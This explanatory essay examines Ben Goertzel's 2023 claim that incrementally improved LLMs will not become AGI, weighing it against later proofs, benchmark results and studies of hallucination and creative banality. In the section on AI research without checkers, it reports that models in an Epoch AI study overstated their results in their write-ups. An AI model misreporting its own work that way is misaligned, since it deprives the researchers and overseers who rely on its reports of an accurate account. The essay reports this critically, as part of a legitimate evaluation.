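# Ben Goertzel's 2023 argument that large language models will not become AGI, and his OpenCog Hyperon alternative

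## What Goertzel claimed in 2023 and which systems the claim covers

Ben Goertzel is an American computer scientist and entrepreneur who has spent most of his career on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that handles many kinds of task and applies what it learns to unfamiliar situations. In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT came out, he published *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023), a long paper on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT. He argued that improving LLMs step by step would not produce human-level AGI with any amount of computing power that people could realistically assemble. He preferred systems in which an LLM is one of several components, and his own candidate is OpenCog Hyperon.

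Goertzel did much to popularize the term "AGI". He chose "Artificial General Intelligence" as the title of a collection of research papers that Springer published in 2005, after discussions with contributors such as Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. A conference series then made the phrase more widely known. Goertzel acknowledges that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the term earlier, in a 1997 article.

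He also has a stake in the answer. Digital Disruption's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over* lists him as head of the SingularityNET Foundation, which supports a decentralised network for AI services, and of the OpenCog Foundation, which develops open-source AGI software. A month after the LLM paper, *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) presented his alternative, with Goertzel as primary author. His stake is no reason to dismiss his argument, but it makes the places where he relies on his own judgement worth noticing. In November 2023 he put the odds of AGI within five years at roughly 60 to 40 in favour, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 211*, so he is not sceptical about AGI in general.

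An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Nearly all LLMs use a network design called the transformer. Developers train the model on enormous amounts of text to predict each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce it. Further training turns the predictor into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. Developers then usually freeze the weights. When someone types a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and this repeats until the answer is complete.

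### The thesis and its four premises

Goertzel argues that incremental improvement of LLMs will not lead to human-level AGI "in practical terms given realizable amounts of compute resources". He leaves open that LLMs could be significant parts of a system that gets there.

The words "in practical terms" are necessary because an argument that LLMs cannot become AGI even in principle would fail. Goertzel reports a demonstration by the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans, who connected a Google language model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external read-write memory. Without any change to the model's weights, the combination could simulate a universal Turing machine, meaning that it could in principle carry out any computation. So the dispute is about what LLMs can learn to do with feasible resources.

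Goertzel does not number his premises, but the argument comes apart into four:

1. Human-capable AGI must match people in every major dimension of human intelligence. Goertzel coined "human-capable" (his abbreviation is HCAGI) because "human-level" is an odd description for a machine that will be far beyond people in some respects.
2. An LLM stores knowledge as a vast set of special cases, with weights that determine which past case bears on the present one. Its output is therefore always "a judicious recycling" of what it has seen.
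3. Attaching tools or memory to an LLM does not change that way of representing knowledge.
4. Scale cannot make up for it at feasible cost.

Goertzel's thesis defines AGI as matching people everywhere, which makes it much easier to defend, since a system that falls short in a single dimension doesn't qualify. A system could prove theorems that no living mathematician can prove and still fall short because it keeps no lasting memory of its own past. Goertzel concedes much more under a looser standard, such as the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's proposal to judge machines by whether they could do most of the tasks that people do for pay. He wrote in 2023 that, by that sort of criterion, an LLM-based system only moderately better than GPT-4 might come "quite close" to human-capable AGI if it had somewhat better grounding in reality and the right interfaces.

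Goertzel's main empirical claim is the one about special cases, and he qualifies it. He accepts that transformers sometimes learn abstract representations, such as an internal picture of an Othello board, but he regards this as a side effect that takes a great deal of repetitive data. To support the premise about resources, one could argue that if a network needs dense coverage of a 64-square board before it abstracts anything, getting equally dense coverage of the world looks hopeless.

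Goertzel's paper contains no compute estimate, no curve relating scale to ability, and no figure for how much compute counts as "realizable", an amount that has grown a great deal since. He relies on intuition instead, writing that it feels "very intuitively clear" to him that no variation on transformers will reach the human level in complex reasoning. Yet he also remarks in the paper that most researchers' intuitions about LLMs had turned out too pessimistic. His thesis depends on the premise about compute, which is the weakest of the four.

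### Closed scope and the core AGI hypothesis

Researchers have traditionally contrasted AGI with "narrow" AI. Goertzel thought "narrow" was a strange word for GPT-4, which covers more subjects than any one person does, so he replaced it with "closed-scope". A closed-scope AI works only within a fixed range of tasks, however wide. It cannot apply what it has learned to qualitatively very different contexts, or reinterpret its task in light of the wider world. (The printed definition has a stray "not" in its first item, which reverses the meaning, but the surrounding text makes the intention plain.) For the LLMs of 2023, he thought, the closed scope was some subset of the tasks that people had written about on the internet by the time of training. Nobody knew how to do many of those tasks a hundred years ago. By the same reasoning, a model trained on all the text of 1923 would be limited to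 tasks that people had written about by then.

Goertzel's argument shifts between comparing LLMs with one person and comparing them with humanity as a whole. Humanity made the advances between 1923 and 2023, but most individuals never extend the range of known tasks. Goertzel partly concedes this in the paper, where he finds it unclear how an LLM would compare with an individual on formal measures of intelligence and claims a clear gap only between LLMs and people collectively. In his interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he made a fairer comparison between two collectives, suggesting that a world filled with eight billion LLMs good enough to graduate from MIT would still never produce an Einstein or a Thelonious Monk.

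This claim rests on what he has called since 2014 the "core AGI hypothesis". The hypothesis is that building and studying broad, strongly generalising intelligence is "at bottom qualitatively different" from building and studying narrower intelligence. Most researchers around the AGI conferences have worked under some version of it. Many who were later drawn to the subject by deep learning hold the opposite view, that steady improvement of present neural networks will lead to human-capable AGI.

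How one reads every new result depends on whether broad and narrow intelligence differ in kind or in degree. A model that masters a thousand more tasks next year is nearer to AGI if the difference is one of degree, but it may only have a wider scope if the difference is one of kind. Goertzel presents the difference in kind as a working assumption on which the field is far from agreement, and he offers no proof of it. His own record gives some reason for doubt. In 2015 he wrote that nobody had shown how to get abstract reasoning or complex language processing out of a purely "subsymbolic" system, a category that includes neural networks. By 2023 a bigger network of a known general type had achieved at least the language processing, and he quoted the passage and admitted that part of it was no longer true.

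### Which systems fall under the claim

Goertzel's claim covers what he calls "Contemporary Interactive Large Language Models" (CILLMs), or, more plainly, LLM-centred systems. These include chatbots, fine-tuned models, and hybrids in which an LLM calls other software, such as the mathematical engine Wolfram Alpha, if the LLM controls the other parts and handles most of the communication with the user.

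The claim does not cover systems in which the LLM neither contributes most of the intelligence nor does most of the coordinating, or descendants of LLMs with radically new architecture or dynamics. Goertzel's examples of such descendants are a transformer trained jointly with a large knowledge graph (a network of explicit facts) and a model that replaces backpropagation with a significantly different learning algorithm. He admitted that the category was imprecise and that including borderline cases could make it meaningless, though he saw no such cases at the time.

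Then there are the improvements that he expected companies to make without leaving the category:

- online learning, meaning that the weights keep changing as new data comes in
- external memory, together with the ability to decide while running when to read it and write to it
- training to make plans that combine several outside tools
- a knowledge graph that the LLM and its tools share

The list was a good forecast of where the industry would put its effort. It also sets the scope of the thesis, because an LLM with every item on the list still counts as an incrementally improved LLM.

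The systems of 2026 differ from those of 2023 in two obvious ways. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which write out long stretches of working before they answer. They also run LLMs as agents, in a loop that feeds the results of each action back to the model so that it can choose the next one. The leading American companies disclose little about architecture, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed more about its R1 reasoning model. The company started with a transformer trained on next-token prediction, then applied reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, so R1 is still a transformer trained by backpropagation.

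Goertzel describes newer systems similarly. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, an interview with Shapira from around the time of GPT-5.5, he said that companies train a model, freeze its weights and attach memory stores to it. For mathematics and programming, they add a loop with a proof checker or a code interpreter, which supplies the contact with reality that the LLM lacks. He cited a leak of some 600,000 lines of code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as evidence of how much "neural-symbolic hackery" surrounds the model. He said that adding such things to an LLM "doesn't go far enough". So he counts these systems as covered by his claim, and they fit his 2023 definition because the LLM picks the tools, writes the code and interacts with the user.

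The surrounding software can still matter a great deal. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, reports two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an agent into unfamiliar interactive environments with no instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Because the adapter preserved the model's own reasoning, it is hard to attribute the higher score to another component.

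OpenAI's Astra is harder to classify. In a passage quoted by the user gleem in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, the cognitive psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of pure LLMs, felt vindicated because the product "explicitly" builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world during some of its most impressive computations. Astra is an LLM-centred system if the LLM writes those models itself, as a programmer would, but not if OpenAI has built a separate symbolic engine that does most of the reasoning. Marcus's description fits either arrangement, though it reads more like an LLM writing code.

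Goertzel's thesis covers reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, since he listed reinforcement learning among the methods developers used to train the LLMs of 2023. But one of his reasons fits these models less well. He attributed both ChatGPT's fabrications and its banality to predicting the most probable continuation, whereas reinforcement learning rewards reasoning models for correct answers.

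The boundary is also inconsistent in places. Goertzel treats joint training with a knowledge graph as a radical novelty in his definition, but when discussing fabrication he presents it as a partial remedy that stays fairly close to the ordinary transformer. Online learning is a bigger problem. In 2023 he counted it as a modest augmentation, but by the interview with Shapira, frozen weights had become a central reason why present methods will not reach AGI. It is therefore unclear whether adding continual learning from experience to an LLM would be one more tweak or would supply one of the missing ingredients. Goertzel could answer that such learning has to overcome catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old skills as it acquires new ones, and that this takes a new learning algorithm, which the definition excludes. That may be right, but the definition would then cover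 LLMs with online learning only if the online learning failed.

Goertzel does not oppose neural networks in general. He told The Jim Rutt Show that a transformer with many more feedback connections, perhaps trained by a method other than backpropagation, was one of several paths to AGI that could work.

### What would count against it

Goertzel warned readers that any particular ability of LLMs would probably have improved by the time they read his paper. He wrote that this did not matter because he cared about "the pattern of achievements vs. confusions" across the whole category. The caveat is reasonable, since nobody should judge a theory of LLMs by one failed school problem. But if developers fix the failures one after another, the pattern will eventually disappear too, and he does not say at what point it would count as gone.

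Goertzel felt sure that no transformer would reach the human level in complex reasoning, which he put at "the PhD research level, let's say". In the 2023 interview he predicted that the next few versions of GPT would manage neither the chains of surprising steps that original science requires nor art that isn't banal, although an average master's thesis in science from a "GPT-6" would not surprise him. AI work in mathematics has since gone well past the PhD level. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI systems helped to produce, with people still setting the agenda and supplying the initial strategies. The ARC-AGI-3 result bears on the idea of closed scope, since a closed-scope system should struggle in unfamiliar environments. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human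 on 96% of the levels. The organisation behind the benchmark cautions that a top score is not proof of AGI, and success in small artificial environments leaves much of the world untested.

On The Jim Rutt Show, Goertzel himself raised the danger of defining AGI as whatever LLMs cannot yet do. His defence was that the architecture of LLMs explains their failures, so he is not just collecting them after the fact. That is a good defence, and it commits him to the failures persisting. His emphasis has moved, though. Writing about GPT-5 Pro, quoted in TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI*, he granted LLMs "incredible intellectual facility" but ranked them below a one-year-old child in the basics of open-ended cognition, such as grounding knowledge in experience. Because human-capable AGI requires every dimension of cognition, his thesis can hold even if reasoning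 is no longer a weakness of LLMs, as long as they still lack something else.

People who say AGI has arrived have been no more precise. After the release of Astra, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Greg Brockman of OpenAI both said it had. The AGI Society observed that neither had specified a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

An LLM-centred system that fell within the 2023 definition and matched people in every major dimension would refute the argument outright. The premises could also fail separately. Results that could not plausibly come from recombining the training data would count against the claim that LLMs only recycle. If added memory and tools removed the limits that Goertzel blames on the LLM's way of storing knowledge, it would hardly matter that the underlying representation was unchanged. The premise about cost is harder to test because it includes no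 figure, so hardly anything could refute it except someone building and paying for the system.

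## Whether LLMs can reason in many steps and produce something new

Goertzel based his case about reasoning on the 2023 versions of GPT-4 and its rivals. None of them scored above 36% on SciBench, a set of university science problems, even with plug-in tools and clever prompting. The models also made some strange mistakes. On a problem from an American school competition, ChatGPT chose a sensible approach and wrote a correct first equation, but then concluded that the greatest common divisor of 18 and another number was 5, which does not divide 18.

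GPT-4 also failed at long multiplication. It gave 5,683,836,626,346,792 for 598384893993 × 9499944, but the product is 5,684,622,983,379,436,392. The first three digits are right, but the answer is about a thousand times too small. Goertzel describes GPT-4's answers here as "relatively close in magnitude", which fits the next exchange better. There, GPT-4 tried to factor its own wrong answer, and the factors it listed multiply to a number about 2% too large.

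In June 2023, the logician Selmer Bringsjord contributed a puzzle, which was to find an integer n such that, if n is prime, then every positive integer is prime. Any non-prime will do, such as 4, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. GPT-4 "knew" this rule, as Goertzel put it, but could not apply it. By September, before the paper came out, GPT-4 with a code-running tool solved the puzzle, and Goertzel added a note to say so. Researchers had also raised GPT-4's score on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, from 54% to 84%, mainly by prompting it to write programs that tested its answers.

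Goertzel thought such tools made sense for a product but had little to do with how a student builds a mental model of a problem and reasons inside it. He did not expect the tools to take transformers to "the PhD research level" in complex reasoning.

### Why errors multiply and what stops them

His main reason was that "bullshit compounds multiplicatively". If one step of a long argument is plausible nonsense, everything after it is probably useless.

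LLMs seem unlikely to complete long chains of reasoning without error. If each step independently succeeds with probability p and a single bad step ruins the result, then n steps succeed with probability p^n. A model that gets 95% of its steps right would complete 100 steps with probability 0.95^100, which is about 0.006, or once in 170 attempts.

Now add a check that catches a share c of the errors and sends the model back to try the step again. An attempt can be correct, with probability p, or wrong and undetected, with probability (1 − p)(1 − c). Otherwise the check catches the error and the model starts the step over. So the probability that the step eventually ends correctly is

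p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

If each step is right with probability p = 0.95 and a check catches a fraction c = 0.9 of the errors, retrying the rejected steps raises accuracy to about 0.995 per step. The chance of completing 100 steps correctly then rises from 0.6% to about 59%, and the model needs only about 105 attempts instead of 100. Longer chains need better checks. At 1,000 steps, the same check gives a success rate of only 0.5%, but one that catches 99% of errors raises it to 59%.

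This calculation assumes that retries are independent and that the check never rejects a correct step, but real systems can violate both assumptions. A model that misunderstands a concept will probably repeat its mistake on every retry, and if it checks its own work, it may approve the mistake too. Goertzel saw part of this problem when he warned that a system producing less nonsense might have nothing to say. In the formula, p would then be zero for that step, and retrying would not help.

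Still, his argument depends on the unstated premise that errors stay in the chain once the model makes them. People make errors too, and mathematicians finish long proofs because they and their colleagues go back and check. The MATH result in his own paper was already an example of such checking.

Goertzel also quoted research on GPT-3 which found that LLMs could make single deductions correctly but were bad at planning proofs, because they did not explore systematically when several valid steps were available. Checking alone doesn't answer this objection, because an argument can be valid at every step and still not reach the intended conclusion.

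Reinforcement learning helps with both weaknesses when a program can check the results, as it can for problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. Rewarding correct results raises p and encourages habits such as rechecking a result or abandoning a dead end, because attempts with those habits succeed more often. DeepSeek trained a version of R1 without worked examples, and it learned to go back over its own steps.

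A proof checker such as Lean mechanically tests every step of a formal proof while the model is solving the problem. This makes c very close to 1 for logical errors and lets the model keep trying until a step passes.

### Apple's puzzle study of 2025

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested early reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus reported that Claude got less than 80% right with seven discs and almost nothing right with eight. Giving the models the algorithm and asking them only to follow it didn't help. Marcus, who has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise badly beyond their training data, concluded that the chances of such models reaching AGI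 were "truly remote".

The multiplying-errors argument does not explain this result very well. Seven discs take 127 moves and eight take 255, so if Claude had been making independent errors, 80% accuracy at seven discs would imply about 64% at eight. Accuracy instead fell to almost zero, which suggests another cause, and people disagreed about what it was.

Alex Lawsen's rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), argued that the test was flawed. Writing out every move could exceed the models' output limits, some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and models did well on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles when he asked for a short program instead of a list of moves. Failing an unsolvable puzzle is no evidence against a model, but output limits are a weaker explanation for failure at eight discs, since 255 short moves take only a few thousand tokens. Marcus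 considered a different objection, that many people also fail with eight discs, and replied that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability, which is a higher standard than Goertzel's.

The study was decent evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure without running code. It is much weaker evidence about LLMs that can write and run a ten-line program, and Goertzel's thesis covers those LLMs too.

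### The mathematics of 2026

According to the AGI Society, by September 2026 OpenAI was reporting a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with checkable answers. Open problems are a better test of Goertzel's prediction because the FrontierMath answers were already known to someone. AI systems had begun to solve well-known open problems in May.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by an unreleased model, and withdrew three of them for errors in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had worked through about 4,000 problems, so it made publishable progress on roughly 9% of them. Most results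 came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), so people did very little of the work beyond choosing the problems. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which works on formal proof, and readers have to judge the rest by the usual methods.

One of the checkable results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. In *Shtetl-Optimized*, his blog on theoretical computer science, Aaronson (2026) quoted his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and its citations often irrelevant. She also wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the codes that specialists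 normally use for such problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised better citations and exposition in future releases. This sound but terribly written proof is the opposite of what Goertzel expected from LLMs, which was fluent text with unsound reasoning.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture followed a month later. It concerns whether quantum computers can be exponentially faster on random inputs. If a quantum computer reads its input T times, the probability that it answers "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. The conjecture is that if the value of such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has a sizeable influence on it. An ordinary computer can therefore read the most influential bit, then the next, and so on until the value hardly varies. It then has the quantum computer's answer on most inputs, without needing exponentially more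 reads.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the startup's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, completed a proof on the third day of a run. The proof passed verification in Lean. Two people led the project. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he did not know how much PSI's own software had contributed compared with the model. He thought human mathematicians would very likely have found a proof given some more years.

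People had the largest role in the most famous result. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is a claim about the zeros of a particular function, which determine how precisely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved it. According to his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting and found the right setting to try this for the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

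The proof shows how useful a checker is when errors can accumulate over many steps. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, which he estimated at more than 250,000 pages (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). If each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error and nobody checked, the chance that the whole proof was sound would be about 4 in 100 million. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies the proof after four checks: that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves that exact statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof.

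Goertzel's prediction about PhD-level reasoning was therefore wrong, at least for mathematics. He can't easily reply that these systems have moved beyond the transformer, because he describes the systems of 2026 as LLMs with additions. Many others also underestimated these systems. Professional-grade forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year, as Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026).

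Goertzel's claim that LLMs only recycle is harder to settle. PSI acknowledges that its proof builds on earlier mathematicians' ideas, and a group of experts who read it said that it "draws on and extends several lines of work". Most good human mathematics could be called recycling on the same grounds. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had connected. If such a connection counts as recycling, the term doesn't distinguish LLMs from mathematicians.

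Goertzel makes a better version of the claim when he distinguishes between blending concepts by their surface features and blending them by their deep structure. His collaborator Alexey Potapov gave an example of the second kind that he thought LLMs could not manage, which was to work out from basic facts about spaceships and gravity how a spaceship can use a planet's gravity to change course. The Riemann proof contains something of this second kind. An older argument solves a related problem in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers, and it depends on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a polynomial vanishes at a point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, constructions that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. The chain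 looks nothing like multiplicity, so the replacement relies on what multiplicity does in the older proof. Alpöge had led Claude to the place where this could work, so they share the credit.

Some of the autumn's other results are even harder to explain as recombination. In late November OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows as the matrices get larger, is exactly 9/4. The difficult half was showing that no method can do better. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving any lower limit above 2 on the exponent to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

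### Research without a proof checker

Goertzel's argument about errors was less about mathematics than about "real work in science or economics or philosophy", where no program can certify each step. Williams suggests that the ability to prove theorems may not transfer far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Astra's scores are uneven in that way. It scored nearly perfectly on FrontierMath, but the AGI Society lists it at 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

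Two studies of whether AI can do AI research give Goertzel some support. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

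One method and two questions are not much evidence, and many capable researchers would also fail to invent a particular good method on demand. But the pattern fits the formula above. Experiments are a slow, expensive and noisy check, so the model gets far fewer useful retries than it would from Lean. Its written conclusions go unchecked unless a person reads them, and both models in Epoch's study wrote incorrect conclusions that made their work look better. This narrows Goertzel's 2023 claim to one that LLMs reason unreliably over many steps where checking is weak.

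### Banality

Goertzel also thought that LLMs were hopelessly dull. To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4 for a poem "honoring the beauty of failure, in the style of beat poetry" and got neat rhyming verses. It mostly kept rhyming when he asked it not to, and still wrote in stanzas when he asked for none. Asking for something less clichéd made no difference. All three poems he printed contain the word "tapestry" and something smoky. He compared them with Allen Ginsberg's "Ode to Failure", in which Alexander the Great fails to find more worlds to conquer and the poet hurries to finish because of his high blood pressure.

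Ginsberg is a demanding comparison, and Goertzel admits that most people could not write the GPT-4 poems nearly as well. He expected a modest upgrade to fix the trouble with stanzas, but he blamed the dullness on next-token prediction.

Goertzel's own paper contains evidence that the transformer architecture can't be the whole cause of LLMs' bland output. For his rock band, Desdemona's Dream, he used transformers trained on Philip K. Dick and on his own writing, and they produced lyrics such as "it will radiate out like a wasp". He dismissed this as imitation, which it may be, but it isn't banal. The training data, and the way developers turn a model into a polite assistant, must also matter a good deal.

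Later studies support Goertzel's claim that LLMs produce similar output. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) tested many LLMs on open-ended requests and found that each model tended to repeat itself and that models from different companies gave strikingly similar answers. Most of their metaphors about time, for example, described it as a river or a weaver. People can be unoriginal too, but a large group of them would give more varied answers.

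The evidence on quality is mixed. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared LLMs with trained writers at imitating 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Expert readers, who were not told which passages were human, strongly preferred the human ones when the LLMs had only instructions and examples. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the experts preferred ChatGPT's passages. Goertzel had guessed that fine-tuning on Ginsberg would improve the poems, but said they would still lack the overall coherence of Ginsberg's own work. Passages of 450 words are too short to test that.

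## Whether LLMs lack grounding, memory and goals of their own

Goertzel also compared LLMs with the human mind as cognitive scientists understand it, and concluded that they lack several of its parts. He took his list of parts from the Standard Model of Mind, which John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom published in 2017 to summarize what several long-running computer models of human thought had in common.

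In the Standard Model, working memory is a temporary space that the other parts share. Declarative memory stores facts and concepts for the long term, and procedural memory stores skills, meaning knowledge of what to do and when. Perception adds symbols to working memory, and motor control turns symbols from it into movement. A cycle that repeats about every 50 milliseconds connects the parts. In each cycle, procedural memory selects one action that suits the contents of working memory, such as recalling a fact, taking a step in an argument or starting to move a hand. The action changes working memory, and the next cycle starts from there. Planning and conversation are long sequences of these cycles, with no special module for either. Learning is continuous and happens as a side effect of acting.

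This checklist is reasonable, but it isn't a settled theory. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord questioned whether the evidence that models of the mind have converged is good enough to support a standard model. The checklist also doesn't quite match Goertzel's thesis, because human-capable AGI has to do what people can do but doesn't need the same parts. A missing part therefore counts against LLMs only if nothing else can do its job.

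### Fabrication and grounding

Goertzel quotes a user who asked ChatGPT for references on the mathematics of lists and got five made-up ones. One of the links led to a paper on "grain mixes for subgrade layers". In a more serious case, ChatGPT accused a law professor of harassing a student on a class trip that never took place, and cited a newspaper article that did not exist.

He traced this to next-token prediction. A model is likely to produce a fact that appears often in its training data, but where there is little data, a falsehood that resembles the data may be more likely than the truth.

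Goertzel attributed this to a lack of grounding, the link between a word and the thing, experience or procedure it stands for. ChatGPT could often explain how to solve a type of equation but then fail to solve an example, even though it could do all the elementary operations involved, at least with a calculator. Goertzel thought connecting the model to a knowledge graph would help somewhat, but the grounding would be weak unless the graph itself came from a system's experience of acting in the world. He wrote that a thorough fix would need an architecture that compares hypotheses with reality at a basic level.

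In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) agree with Goertzel that the problem starts with training models to imitate text. If a model can't tell a true statement from a plausible false one, this training will produce some falsehoods. They add that the falsehoods survive later training because developers optimise models for tests that reward guessing.

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right still earns 0.1 points on average, so a model should never answer "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses k points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)k on average, which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only when its answer has more than a 75% chance of being right.

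Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the most influential existing tests, which would be far easier than developing a new architecture. The change would not do much for grounding, though, because a model that answers "I don't know" more often gives fewer made-up answers without gaining any information about the world.

The published error rates are hard to compare. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on an internal test, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On launch day the company changed the figure to 2%, then back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how many questions the test contained. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, found a rate of 51% on its own knowledge benchmark, down from 92%.

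Both 4.2% and 51% could be right. When Artificial Analysis introduced its measure in 2025, it divided the number of wrong answers by the number of questions that a model either got wrong or declined to answer. If that is still the definition, a model that gets 90 questions right, gets 5 wrong and declines 5 has a rate of 50%, although it gets only 5% of all the questions wrong. Astra's 51% would then mean that when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer instead of declining about half the time. Goertzel's explanation and Kalai's both predict such wrong answers. The fall from 92% to 51% in one generation favours Kalai's, unless OpenAI also made a large, undisclosed change to the architecture.

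### World models

A world model is a part of a system whose components, and the relations between them, match those of something outside the system. Goertzel's main example of a transformer that had learned one was Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the move lists of many games of Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. The network learned to predict the next move from only the names of the squares played, without being given any information about a board.

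The researchers then trained a second network, known as a probe, which could work out what was on each of the 64 squares from Othello-GPT's internal activity alone. When they altered the internal record of a square, Othello-GPT's predicted moves changed too, which showed that it was using the record to make its predictions. Training would produce such a record because which moves are legal depends on where all the discs are, and keeping track of the discs takes much less capacity than memorising sequences of moves.

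Goertzel doubted that this would carry over to the real world, because the world has vastly more parts than an Othello board and text covers the relations between them far less thoroughly. He expected an LLM's picture of the world to consist of fragments that are not quite consistent with one another. ChatGPT's behaviour at the time fitted this expectation. It answered fewer than half the questions correctly on StepGame, a test of spatial reasoning, and it could draw the letter H out of typed characters but misread letters drawn the same way.

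ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of half of this argument, because the player of each small game must work out by experiment what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. Earlier in 2026 the best models could barely play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Under the same standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%.

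ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a navigation program for a maze game, then added programs for combat and for moving guards, and used another to check its predictions against what it observed. Goertzel had thought that comparing hypotheses with reality would have to be part of the architecture, but here the LLM wrote a program to do it.

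Astra also needed very little experience. With its reasoning kept between requests, it used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median person who completed the level. This is strong evidence that a transformer, at least after all its other training, doesn't need dense, repetitive data about each new domain before it can represent it abstractly. But the games are small worlds with fixed rules, so Goertzel's point about size still holds, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

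Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter, which kept the model's reasoning between requests. In the standard setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. ARC Prize tested both setups at several levels of reasoning effort, which is roughly how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Reasoning kept between requests |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
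| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

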